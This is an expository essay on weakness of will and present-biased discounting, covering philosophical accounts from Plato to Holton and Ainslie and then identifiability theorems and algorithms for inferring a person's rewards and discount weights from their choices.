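Plato's account is close to a discount function. On Monday evening, the smoker's lost health looks like 4 when it is really 8, and if she measured it correctly she would abstain. For Plato, the 4 is a false belief that better information could correct. In the economic model, however, she may know that the loss will be worth 8 to her when it comes but count it as 4 because she cares less about later losses, so telling her more about lung disease might not change what she does.

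The comparison with eyesight also suggests a reply to Socrates. A distant tower still looks small to someone who knows its height. If pleasures work the same way, the smoker could judge the loss correctly and still feel drawn to the nearer pleasure. Plato has Socrates assert that measurement would take away the appearance's power, but anyone who thinks people can knowingly act against their better judgment (clear-eyed akrasia) will reject that claim.

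Aristotle wanted to keep the common-sense view that people can act against what they know, without making it too mysterious. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes two people who may behave identically. An intemperate person pursues the present pleasure because they think they should, while a person who lacks self-control pursues it even though they don't think they should. Similarly, an observer can't tell a contented smoker from a regretful one by how much they smoke.

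Aristotle explains weakness of will by saying that someone can have knowledge without using it. Acting on a general belief, such as "dry foods are good for all humans", also requires a particular one, such as "this food is dry". Someone with a strong appetite may hold the general belief but fail to use the particular one. In another case, a person believes they should avoid sweets, but also that sweet things are pleasant and that this thing is sweet. If they have an appetite for sweets, they act on the thought of pleasure, and the prohibition has no effect.

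Aristotle compares people acting from weakness of will to those who are asleep, mad or drunk. Saying the right things doesn't prove that they fully know them, since even a drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles. If this is right, when a smoker mutters "I shouldn't be doing this" as she lights up, her words are little evidence of what she judges at that moment. Aristotle admits that his view is close to Socrates' position, because the knowledge that would have stopped her isn't fully active when she acts.

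A reweighting model can reproduce this by giving future health almost no weight while the craving lasts. But the weights then change because of appetite, not delay, so two cigarettes available equally soon could get different weights depending on whether the smoker had just had one.

Many lapses, however, do not resemble drunkenness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes J. L. Austin's example of a college dinner where the ice cream is divided into one portion per person. Austin is tempted to take two portions and does so, without snatching or losing control. Austin thought that people often give in to temptation calmly, and it is hard to believe that they have always lost sight of what they are doing.

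### Conflict at the moment of acting

Donald Davidson's essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) tries to make room for such cases. Davidson found three claims plausible, although they seem to contradict one another:

1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another, and believes that they are free to do either, then they will do the first intentionally if they do either intentionally.
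2. If a person judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, they want to do it more.
3. People sometimes act akratically.

Suppose that the smoker judges it better to abstain. The second claim implies that she wants to abstain more than she wants to smoke. The first then implies that she will abstain if she does either intentionally. It therefore seems that she cannot smoke intentionally.

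According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered". Many judgements we make while deliberating are relative to a reason. A smoker may judge that abstaining is better in light of her health, but that smoking is better in light of the pleasure. She may then judge that abstaining is better in light of all her reasons together. But this is still a judgement about what her reasons support, and she has not yet concluded outright that abstaining is better. The encyclopedia compares her to Hercule Poirot, who may see that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty.

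The first two claims rule out acting against an outright judgement. Davidson's akratic person acts against only the judgement relative to all their reasons, so the three claims are consistent. Davidson considered such a person irrational because they break what he called the principle of continence, which is to do what all one's available relevant reasons support. The smoker has a reason to smoke, but in her own view she has no adequate reason to smoke instead of abstaining.

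A defender of reweighting could borrow this structure. The smoker's judgement in light of all her reasons might be based on the weights she had on Sunday, when she counted the cigarette and her health equally, and her outright judgement on Monday's weights. She could then see, as she lit the cigarette, that her reasons taken together were against it.

But most later philosophers think Davidson left out the hardest case. Michael Bratman's example is Sam, who is depressed and has drunk most of a bottle of wine, although he needs a clear head early the next morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Sam seems to have reached an outright conclusion and acted against it. Davidson must deny that this is possible, and so must anyone who identifies a person's judgement with their current weighted total.

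Alfred Mele, whose account the encyclopedia also describes, rejects the second of Davidson's claims. He thinks that how strongly a person wants something may not match how highly they value it. One cause is that rewards that seem close can motivate people more than their reflective value justifies. This lets the defender give a better answer, that the shifting weights affect motivation but not judgement. Suppose Sam values the wine at 5 and the clear head at 8, and gives the future half weight in his motivation but full weight in his judgement. He judges that abstaining is better, by 8 to 5, but he is more motivated to drink, by 5 to 4. He therefore drinks, although what he tells his friend is true.

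This answer has a price, because Sam now has two totals at the same moment and his choices depend on only one of them. Someone who has changed their mind about the wine would pour the same glass at the same time. An observer would have to learn Sam's judgement from something else, perhaps from what he says. (Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation also separates judgement from craving, but without shifting weights.)

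Another worry is that if people's motives can depart so far from their judgement, they may seem compelled rather than free. Giving tomorrow half weight hardly seems like compulsion, since Sam would still abstain if tomorrow mattered a little more, say 11 instead of 8. If no possible consequence could stop him, it would be much harder to say that he was drinking freely.

### Giving up a resolution

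A person can also be akratic without being weak-willed in Holton's sense, because he counts people as weak-willed only if they unreasonably abandon a resolution. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton (2003) describes a man who is convinced by every argument that he should give up meat, but eats it anyway. The man is akratic but not weak-willed if he has never intended to stop. If he keeps vowing to stop and then giving in, he is weak-willed too.

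Holton has since become less sure that this definition captures what people ordinarily mean. In *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2012), he and May report experiments on the ordinary concept and conclude that neither his earlier account nor Mele's was quite right. People seem to consider several factors when they apply the phrase. But giving up a resolution is still a different failing from akrasia, whatever people call it.

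Reweighting easily explains why resolutions come under pressure, and Holton himself attributes a smoker's changing preferences to hyperbolic discounting. It is harder to find anything in the model that counts as a resolution. A naive agent's plan doesn't constrain its later choices, and a sophisticated agent never makes a plan that it expects to break. A resolute agent keeps its plan whatever happens, which is sometimes a fault. In Holton's example, someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and after a day is far thirstier than they imagined. It would be stubborn to hold out at that point, and drinking would not show weakness of will.

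A modeller could try to separate weak revisions from reasonable ones by calling a revision weak when nothing has changed except the delays. Suppose a person resolves to run five miles tomorrow. If they break a leg in the morning, running has become much worse than when they made the resolution. If they merely feel lazy, as they expected to, the run is no worse than before and the effort has only become immediate. This test gives the right answer about the run, and also about the water, since the thirst turned out to be worse than expected.

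The rule is harder to defend when someone foresaw exactly how thirsty they would be and made the pointless resolution anyway, because it still classes them as weak if they drink. Alison McIntyre, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, would agree that something has gone wrong, since the person tried and failed to manage their own behaviour. But she thinks that sticking to a truly stupid resolution could be a much worse failure of rationality. Whether a resolution was worth keeping depends on the reasons for it, which can't be found by comparing the weights at two times.

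McIntyre also compares two people who break the same resolution. One still thinks the resolution was right. The other decides it wasn't a good idea after all, and so can't be accused of akrasia. McIntyre argues that the first person is usually more rational, because they have at least stayed clear about their reasons. If judgement follows the current weights, everyone who gives in is like the second person. The smoker, for example, would sincerely say on Monday evening that she should be smoking.

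The model could include resolutions by adding a reward for keeping them. If breaking her resolution reduces the smoker's reward by more than 1, the cigarette is worth less than 4 to her on Monday evening and she abstains. Holton considers a version of this proposal but doubts that people care enough about being resolute for its own sake for it to work. He also argues that keeping a resolution feels like a struggle, not like acting on the stronger of two desires. People's pulse and blood pressure rise when they restrain their emotions or thoughts, and Holton concludes that willpower is a separate faculty that takes effort to use. These physical signs are weak evidence for a separate faculty, since one would also expect them if self-control were simply unpleasant, as in Fudenberg and Levine's model.

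### Bargaining with later choices

Ainslie thinks that shifting weights can explain willpower without a separate faculty. For him, a person is a series of motives that are in charge at different times and must bargain with one another. Each night, a smoker most wants to smoke that night and abstain from the next night onwards, but she would rather abstain every night than smoke every night. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but all do worse if everyone keeps cheating.

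The smoker cannot negotiate with the person she will be next week, but she can make a private side bet, like the dieter with the doughnut. Suppose her weights are hyperbolic, with k = 1 per day, and every five days she can choose either a reward of 5 immediately or a reward of 10 a day and a half later. The table gives the value of each reward to her today.

| Choice | 5 at once | 10 after 1.5 days |
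|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 10/2.5 = 4 |
| In 5 days | 5/6 = 0.83 | 10/7.5 = 1.33 |
| In 10 days | 5/11 = 0.45 | 10/12.5 = 0.80 |
| In 15 days | 5/16 = 0.31 | 10/17.5 = 0.57 |
| All four | 6.6 | 6.7 |

If she considers only today's choice, she takes the smaller reward, because 5 is more than 4. If she treats today's choice as settling all four, she waits, because 6.7 is more than 6.6. With only three choices, she would still take the smaller rewards, because together they are worth about 6.3 to her and the larger ones about 6.1.

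She can therefore resist the temptation without locking it away or thinking about something else. Ainslie calls this "eyes open" self-control. He thinks quasi-hyperbolic weights explain it less well, but bundling can work with them too. With β = 0.4 and δ = 1, giving in today is again worth 5 and waiting is worth 4, but bundling just two choices makes waiting better, by 8 to 7.

Holton points out that bundling depends on two beliefs. The smoker must think that she will quit for good if she resists this cigarette, and that she won't if she smokes it. Both beliefs are doubtful. Refusing the first cigarette may be much easier than refusing those that follow, and many people quit only after several attempts, so smoking this one doesn't mean she won't quit.

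Suppose, in the example, that today's choice may settle the other three, but that they may instead go the same way whatever she does now. By waiting, she gives up 1 today and gains about 1.1 if the other choices follow, so waiting is worthwhile only if she is at least 91% sure that they will. With ten choices in the series, she would need to be only about 51% sure. Holton's objection is therefore strong for short series but weaker for a habit like smoking, where a person may face thousands of similar choices.

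People wait longer when choices are bundled. In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) asked 252 American adults to choose between a hypothetical $500 now and $1,000 later, then split the same totals into three or nine instalments, with one decision settling the whole series. People accepted longer delays with instalments, and the longest with nine. The effect was close to what adding up hyperbolic values would predict. But the participants had no later choices to make in the series, so the experiment supports Ainslie's arithmetic more than his account of bargaining.

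Two of the experiments reviewed in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (2019) come closer to what Ainslie describes. Researchers told some participants that their first choice would usually predict their later ones, but left them free to choose differently each time. These participants became more patient, though less so than those whose first choice was binding.

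Bundling also lets the defender explain something close to clear-eyed akrasia. At a single moment, with the same weights, the smoker can see that always waiting is better than always giving in, and that giving in just this once is better still. If she smokes, she acts against a policy she still endorses. Sam's case is harder to explain because he thinks it would be best not to drink tonight and isn't telling himself that tonight is an exception.

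If Ainslie is right, an observer who knew the smoker's rewards and weights exactly might still be unable to predict her choice. She takes the smaller reward if she sees today as an exception, and waits if she sees it as a precedent. Ainslie accepts that his theory therefore doesn't always predict a single choice. Her weights are also harder to infer from her behavior, since her patience might come from gentle discounting or from a strict personal rule.

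### Weakness that does not depend on delay

Some akratic actions have little to do with impatience. Rozemberg (2020), in *S odstupom času*, points out that a person may give in to the worse option even if it comes later than the better one, so long as they want it enough. In an example from Davidson's essay, someone who has just relaxed in bed remembers that they haven't brushed their teeth. They judge that it would be better on the whole to stay put, because one night won't matter and getting up will spoil their sleep, but they get up and brush them anyway. They act against their own judgement by giving up immediate comfort for a small later benefit to their teeth, whereas extra weight on the present would have kept them in bed.

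In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but fails to do it. Huck's better judgement is based largely on Jim's owner's property rights and leaves out his affection for Jim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to explain why some philosophers think acting against one's better judgement can be rational. Huck acts out of friendship, which he will care about next year as much as today, so changing weights can't explain his action by exaggerating a short-term reward.

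Changing weights seem to explain some addictive behavior but not all of it. The philosopher Edmund Henden notes that addicts often take drugs out of habit, even when they no longer enjoy them. If a smoker gets nothing from a cigarette, giving more weight to immediate rewards cannot explain why she lights it. A defender of the changing-weights view can answer that relief from craving is also an immediate reward. This answer is plausible for a smoker who hasn't had a cigarette all day, but less so for one who lights up without noticing.

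Reweighting is therefore most convincing for people who plan to resist a pleasure, come to think it worth having when it is near, and regret it afterwards. It fits Holton's weak-willed people fairly well if the model also includes their resolutions. It fits Sam only if the weights govern what moves him rather than what he judges best, and it doesn't fit Huck or the person brushing their teeth. A defender might include them by letting the weights depend on a reward's vividness and the strength of the person's feelings about it, as well as its delay. But if weights can change for any reason, the model can fit any choice. It would be safer to keep the weights tied to delay and accept that some weakness of will has other causes.

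## Theorems on what choices can reveal about rewards and weights

Two people with different weights can make the same choices with the same probabilities. Suppose each can have a treat now or a benefit later. Both follow the softmax rule with α = 1, and δ = 1, so only β discounts the benefit. One person has β = 0.5 and values the treat at 6 and the benefit at 10. The benefit counts for only 5, so the treat leads by 6 − 5 = 1. Under the softmax rule, this lead equals the natural logarithm of the odds of taking the treat, so this person takes it about 73% of the time. The other person has β = 1 and values the treat at 11 and the benefit at 10. The treat again leads by 1, so this person takes it just as often.

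The person with β = 0.5 is tempted, while the person with β = 1 is keen on the treat. An adviser who gave both rewards full weight would tell the tempted person to wait and the keen person to go ahead. But the adviser could not tell which person was which by watching their choices, no matter how many evenings they watched.

We can tell the two people apart by having them choose in advance. If they choose today between a treat next week and a benefit the week after, the tempted person halves both rewards, so their log-odds of choosing the treat are 3 − 5 = −2, and they choose it only about 12% of the time. The keen person's log-odds are still +1.

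Even so, the observer cannot determine β from the advance choice. Log-odds of 1 on the day and −2 in advance would also fit someone with β = 0.8 who values the treat at 15 and the benefit at 17.5, or someone with β = 0.25 who values them at 4 and 12. The observer can rule out β = 1 and tell that the benefit is worth more than the treat, but not how much more.

To find β, the observer could offer a choice between the treat and nothing. For the tempted person, the log-odds of taking the treat would be 6 if it were immediate and 3 if it were a week away. Dividing the second by the first gives β, which is 0.5 here. This works only if having nothing is worth 0 and choices are equally noisy at both times. The person's tastes must also stay the same between the two times, which is a problem for experiments that use advance choices.

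### Any reward can explain any behaviour

So far the observer has known everything about how both people turn rewards into choices except the value of β. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without knowing how a person turns rewards into choices. Their observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation but assumes nothing about how rational the person is.

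Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner (their term for a behavioural model). The proof is one line long, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the observed behaviour. For example, someone who smokes every day might value smoking, health or stamp collecting, if their planner leads to smoking whatever the rewards are.

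Such a planner looks contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't help rule it out. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward function.

Every explanation that fits the behaviour also contains a description of it, since running the planner on the rewards reproduces the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. But some absurd explanations add only a few lines to that description:

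- The planner always produces the observed behaviour, and every reward is 0.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.

According to these explanations, the smoker either wants nothing, always gets exactly what they want, or always does what they like least. All are about as short as an explanation can be.

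A sensible explanation is probably much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to state how strong this effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the sensible explanation is longer but do not prove it.

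They prove that simplicity cannot be used to tell an explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct explanation, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it does anything else, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. The tempted person would now value the treat at −6 and the benefit at −10, and would aim for the lowest weighted total. They would still choose the treat 73% of the time on the day and 12% of the time in advance. No choice, including the one made in advance, can expose the reversal, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation.

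The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. The choice between reward functions that predict the same behavior matters a great deal, because a helper who acted on the reversed rewards would work against the tempted person. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a helper without assumptions does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

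One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the correct explanation is just "0" and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their result to languages that can express simple operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. This seems fair, because anyone designing a language to favor the correct explanation would already have to know it. They also show that the problem remains even if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

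Most people would object that nobody consistently pursues what they value least. This is surely true, but an observer can't establish it from behaviour or from a preference for simplicity, and so has to assume it. Armstrong and Mindermann, who agree that people often reach similar judgements about what others want, call such assumptions "normative" because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The assumption that people weight later rewards by β and δ and otherwise choose sensibly is also normative, and quite strong.

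Some of the missing information might come from how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better.

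If an observer could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, they could conclude that she wanted the money. But they would first have to know which processes in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob, and this would require assumptions too.

### Unknown weights on the future

An observer who assumes that people discount quasi-hyperbolically can rule out the absurd planners, but still has to find β, δ and the rewards. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study this problem for a sophisticated person who makes one choice in each of several periods. The observer knows exactly how often the person picks each option in each situation, and how each choice affects the situations that follow. The observer also sets the reward for one option, such as buying nothing,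 to 0 throughout.

Their Theorem 1 is that, whatever values of β and δ the observer tries, exactly one set of rewards fits the choices perfectly. The proof works backwards from the last period:

1. In the last period there is no future to consider, so the log-odds of choosing an option over the reference option are simply its reward.
2. These rewards determine how much it is worth to reach the last period in each possible situation.
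3. One period earlier, the log-odds are the option's reward plus βδ times the difference that the option makes to expected future value. Since the observer has chosen β and δ, they can calculate the future part and subtract it. What remains is the reward.
4. The observer repeats this for each earlier period until they reach the first.

A wrong guess about β therefore gives wrong rewards without making the fit worse. In the opening example, if the benefit is worth 10, the treat must be worth 1 + 10β, which is 6 if β is 0.5, 8 if it is 0.7 and 11 if it is 1. No amount of data on the same choice would be evidence against any of these values.

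Economists can infer more from choices by assuming that an option gives the same immediate reward in two situations that lead to different futures. They call this an exclusion restriction, because it excludes some feature of the situation from the reward. Suppose the treat is equally enjoyable every day, but the later benefit is worth 14 instead of 10 on some days. On those days, the tempted person's log-odds fall from 1 to 6 − 7 = −1, and the keen person's fall from 1 to 11 − 14 = −3. The extra 4 units of benefit lower the log-odds by 2 for the tempted person and by 4 for the keen person, so their weights on the benefit are 0.5 and 1.

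Abbring and colleagues look for such restrictions in household purchases of margarine. They assume that how much a household gains from buying one brand does not depend on what rival brands cost that day. But today's prices help predict future prices, which matter to a household that tends to stick with the brand it bought last. A household that looks ahead may avoid getting used to a brand that will usually be expensive. How much it responds to the rivals' prices therefore shows how much weight it gives to the future. If the household is already loyal to the brand, buying it again changes nothing, and the restriction can't be used to measure that weight. They find 3,400 usable pairs of situations.

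The observer needs at least three periods to separate β from δ. A reward one period away has weight βδ, so two periods reveal only this product. A reward two periods away has weight βδ², and dividing this by βδ gives δ. Abbring and colleagues prove that, with two suitable exclusion restrictions, only a limited number of pairs of β and δ can fit the choices. If there are ten periods and both restrictions apply to the first, at most 81 pairs can fit. Each pair comes with its own set of rewards. If no pair fits, the observer should reject the model.

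This approach can also reveal present bias in data that contain no plans. An observer can assume that β = 1, use one restriction to find δ and therefore the rewards, and then use the other restriction as a test. If the test fails, no single exponential discount function fits the person's choices at different times, and a β below 1 may explain why.

In practice, β and δ are hard to estimate separately. Suppose their true values are 0.8 and 0.5, so that rewards one and two periods away have weights of 0.4 and 0.2. If the observer measures the nearer weight correctly but measures the farther one as 0.25, they will estimate δ as 0.625 and β as 0.64, although the product is still 0.4. The full calculation is more complicated because the person also anticipates their own later choices, but it has the same problem. In the three-period model, β and δ appear only as the product βδ in all but one term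 of the equations.

Abbring and colleagues simulated this model with a million people and the same true values. When they used the exact choice probabilities, they recovered both β and δ. They then generated 100 sets of choices that varied by chance, as real data would. The estimates spread out along the curve on which βδ = 0.4, so they estimated the product fairly accurately but not β and δ separately.

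The product βδ is enough to predict some choices but not to give advice. Someone with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 and someone with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 both give the next period a weight of 0.4. If they can have either a treat worth 6 now or a benefit worth 10 next period, both choose the treat, because the delayed benefit counts for only 4. An adviser who removes the present bias by setting β to 1 would value the benefit at 5 for the first person and 8 for the second, and so would tell the first to take the treat and the second to wait.

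An observer who overlooks present bias will mistake it for ordinary impatience. When Abbring and colleagues fitted an exponential model to their simulated choices, they estimated δ at 0.40, the product of the true β and δ. An earlier analysis of the margarine data also assumed exponential discounting and found a δ of 0.41 per week. Some of that extreme impatience might be present bias, but Abbring and colleagues have not published their own estimates because the data are proprietary.

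Their results apply only to sophisticated people, and they say their method does not readily extend to naive or partly naive people. Hanming Fang and Yang Wang proposed a proof for partly naive people in a 2015 study of decisions about mammograms. Abbring and Daljord later showed that the proof was incorrect and incomplete. Abbring and colleagues think it may still be possible to identify the model's β and δ.

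### Ambiguity that remains when the weights are known

Knowing the weights exactly would not solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who has unlimited data and knows the person's discount function, how noisy their choices are, how each action affects what happens next, and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or resolute.

The remaining ambiguity comes from the softmax rule. Choices under this rule depend only on the differences between the options' total values, so adding the same amount to every option in a situation doesn't change what the observer sees. Skalse and Abate's Theorems 6 and 7 state that this is the only ambiguity left for sophisticated and naive people, respectively. The rewards therefore contain one unknown number for each situation, and any values for these numbers correspond to some reward function.

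Both theorems assume that every sequence of decisions ends within a fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, hyperbolic weights can add up to infinity, so the value of a plan may be undefined. Skalse and Abate have no equivalent result for resolute people.

The ambiguity does not matter to an observer who only wants to predict what the person will do in the same environment, because all the remaining reward functions imply the same behaviour as long as the weights stay the same. But they can imply different behaviour when the observer combines the rewards with different weights, for example to work out what the person would do without present bias.

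Suppose that an observer knows the tempted person's β is 0.5 and sees them choose the treat with log-odds of 1. The treat may be worth 6 and the benefit 10, or the treat may be worth 1 and the benefit nothing. Both fit the choices equally well, because at half weight, a drop of 10 in the benefit offsets a drop of 5 in the treat. But if the benefit gets its full weight, the person should wait in the first case and take the treat in the second.

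Skalse and Abate's Theorem 8 uses the same method. If we add x to the immediate reward for one option, and x/d(t) to a reward that arrives t periods later if the person chooses the other, the two additions cancel out under the discount function d. Under a discount function with a different weight at t, the additions differ in value, so a large enough x, positive or negative, will change which option is best.

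Theorem 8 compares the person's discount function with another that the observer wants to apply. If the two differ at any delay short enough to matter, there is at least one environment in which the observer can go wrong. In that environment, whatever the true rewards are, some other reward function implies the same behaviour as the true rewards under the person's discount function but different behaviour under the observer's. If the person's discounting is not exponential, the observer also can't work out which plan would be best under exponential discounting, whatever δ they choose.

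Theorem 9 shows that nearly all environments that end within a fixed number of steps are of this kind. It requires that the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one situation before the end, and that the two discount functions give the next period different weights. Someone with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 gives the next period a weight of 0.665, so the theorem applies if the observer drops β and uses a weight of 0.95. It doesn't apply if the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.25 and the observer uses δ = 0.8, because both then give the next period a weight of 0.8. Theorem 8 still applies to that pair.

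The gym example, with its weights of 1/(1 + t), shows what a misleading reward function might look like. Suppose buying the membership is worth 20 more, and both exercising and going home from inside the gym are worth 40 less. At the door, the loss of 40 is one step away and counts for 20, which cancels out the gain. Inside, both options lose the same amount. Naive, sophisticated and resolute people therefore all behave as before. But if every step had full weight, buying a membership and exercising would be worth 13 under the original rewards and −7 under the altered ones. So the observer can't tell from the person's behaviour whether to recommend exercising or staying at home.

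Theorems 8 and 9 show that misleading reward functions like this exist, but not that one is likely to be true or that a learning system would choose it. The altered gym rewards are odd, since the person would have to enjoy paying for the membership and find it dreadful to walk out of the building. An observer could rule them out by assuming that going home is worth the same whether the person starts at the door or inside, although other alternatives would remain. This assumption is another exclusion restriction, and the theorems don't account for it because they allow any rewards in each situation.

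### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

The misleading reward function in these theorems also depends on the environment, so observing the same person in another environment may show that it is wrong. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain by counting why one environment is not enough. With n situations and k options in each, there are nk rewards to find. The frequencies of the options in each situation add up to 1, so they provide only k − 1 independent numbers per situation, or n(k − 1) in total. That leaves n unknowns, one for each situation.

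Cao and colleagues then consider two people who have the same rewards but discount at different rates or face different consequences for their actions. They prove that if the two cases differ enough, the two people's choices together determine the rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect choices in their model. Two such cases are usually enough, and both can come from one person observed twice.

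For example, suppose someone with a known δ of 0.9 values a treat at 6 and a benefit at 10. The log-odds of taking the treat are 6 − 9 = −3 if the benefit arrives after one day and 6 − 8.1 = −2.1 if it arrives after two. The extra day reduces the benefit's weight by 0.09 and raises the log-odds by 0.9, so the benefit must be worth 0.9 / 0.09 = 10, and the treat −3 + 9 = 6.

Small measurement errors can make this calculation very inaccurate. If the observer's measurement of the change in log-odds is off by 0.09, their estimate of the benefit will be off by 1. If δ is 0.99, the two weights are closer together, and the same error will put the estimate off by about 9. Cao and colleagues warn that statistical error is unavoidable and that the result is stable only if the two cases are sufficiently different.

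Their theorem assumes exponential discounting at known rates, so it doesn't cover the tempted person. But the same method works in the opening example if the observer knows that β is 0.5. Log-odds of 1 on the day and −2 in advance then fit only a treat worth 6 and a benefit worth 10. If β is unknown, many combinations remain possible. And if the planner is entirely unknown, watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed rewards fit the person's behaviour in every one.

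An advance choice can settle the rewards only if we restrict what the rewards can be. If they can be anything, Theorem 9 also applies to an environment that includes both the advance choice and the later one. For example, the person might enjoy feeling virtuous when they turn down next week's treat, or a treat might taste better if they ordered it in advance. The calculation excludes these possibilities by assuming that the treat is worth the same however the person came to choose it, and that making the choice in advance has no reward of its own. These assumptions seem reasonable for many everyday choices, and they are easier to defend than a direct guess about what the person values.

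Abbring and colleagues think that demand for commitment may be more promising evidence than the exclusion restrictions they studied. Suppose the tempted person is sophisticated and can take next week's treat off the menu. Seen from today, the benefit is worth 5 and the treat 3, and the person expects to choose the treat 73% of the time. Leaving the treat on the menu is therefore worth about 3.5 on average, so they would give up to about 1.5 today to remove it. The keen person would give up nothing. At the time, Abbring and colleagues knew of no study that had formally used this kind of evidence to identify β and δ in models like theirs.

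Present bias is difficult to detect without commitments or advance choices, because a record of what someone did does not include the plans they abandoned. In *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) study what can still be inferred from such a record. They start with a test by Laura Blow, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford of whether a household's spending over time fits sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounting. They show that the test is too lenient, because some records pass it even though no such household could have produced them. The test can also accept the wrong weights, because some records that only one pair of β and δ can explain, with δ below 1, also pass with δ = 1.

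Echenique and Tserenjigmid get clearer results when they observe the same person choosing from several menus. Their tests do not assume a particular discount function. To adapt one of their examples, suppose two cafés, the Red and the Blue, both serve salad and soup. On Monday the Blue also has cake, and on Tuesday the Red does. Someone goes to the Red on Monday and the Blue on Tuesday, and eats salad both times.

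This person can't be naive if they have a strict favourite among their plans and the same preferences on both days. A naive person goes wherever they can carry out their favourite plan. If they were naive, going to the Red on Monday would mean that they preferred salad or soup there to anything at the Blue. But they could have had the same dishes at the Red on Tuesday, when they went to the Blue. A sophisticated person might well avoid the Red when it serves cake, because they expect that they would order the cake.

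Suppose that someone goes to the café with the cake on both days but never eats any, choosing salad at the Blue and soup at the Red. A naive person could do this by planning to have cake each time and then changing their mind. A sophisticated person could not, because they would know that they would eat salad at the Blue and soup at the Red whether or not cake was on the menu. They would go to the café with the meal they preferred and have no reason to switch.

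Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, if a person never makes the same first choice twice, patterns of these two kinds are the only ones that can rule out the naive and the sophisticated models. The tests need choices from several menus, so they suit laboratory experiments better than household surveys. They also don't show why a person avoids the cake, since Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, whose weights never change, would avoid it too.

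## Inference algorithms tested on simulated choices and human judges

In 2016, Evans and colleagues presented an algorithm that infers a person's preferences from a few walks to restaurants. It uses the idea that someone's route can show more about temptation than where they end up eating. In their example, Alice and Beth each cross a small grid town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, one slightly nearer to the starting point. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the farther donut shop, and she goes in for a donut. Beth takes a longer route that avoids that shop and eats at the café.

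Alice's walk is inefficient whatever she likes best. If she wanted a donut, she could have gone to the nearer branch, and if she wanted the café, she could have kept walking. Beth's detour is inefficient too, unless she wanted to avoid something on the short route. An observer who treats all inefficiency as random error ignores this information.

### From rewards to routes and back

In the model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be enjoyable at first and unpleasant afterwards. The weights are hyperbolic. Seen from d steps beforehand, the value of taking action a in situation s is

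V(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of V(s′, a′, d + 1),

where U is the reward function, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action that the walker expects to take there. The walker follows the softmax rule, and d is 0 whenever they actually take a step.

Naive and sophisticated walkers differ only in how they predict a′. A naive walker uses the delay d + 1, as if they would still have today's weights when they got there. A sophisticated walker uses a delay of 0, as they will when they actually choose.

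A made-up example with k = 1 and no noise shows how this produces the two walks. A donut gives a reward of 10 on arrival and −5 a step later, and the café gives 5 on arrival and 10 a step later. At the start, the farther donut shop is four steps away and the café is six. The donut's discounted value is 10/5 − 5/6, or about 1.2, and the café's is 5/7 + 10/8, or about 2.0, so Alice sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut's value is 10 − 5/2 = 7.5, while the café is still two steps away and its value is about 4.2, so she goes in for a donut.

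Beth has the same rewards and weights but knows that she would go in too, so for her the short route leads to a donut worth 1.2. The nearer donut shop, three steps away, is worth 10/4 − 5/5 = 1.5. A detour that reaches the café in eight steps is worth about 1.6, so she takes it. If the detour were one step longer, it would be worth 1.4, and she would go straight to the nearer donut shop.

The algorithm infers five unknowns together from a walk: the rewards, the walker's beliefs about which shops are open, the discount strength k, the noise level α, and whether the walker is naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. It starts with a uniform prior over a bounded range for each, then updates the probability of every combination on a grid of possible values.

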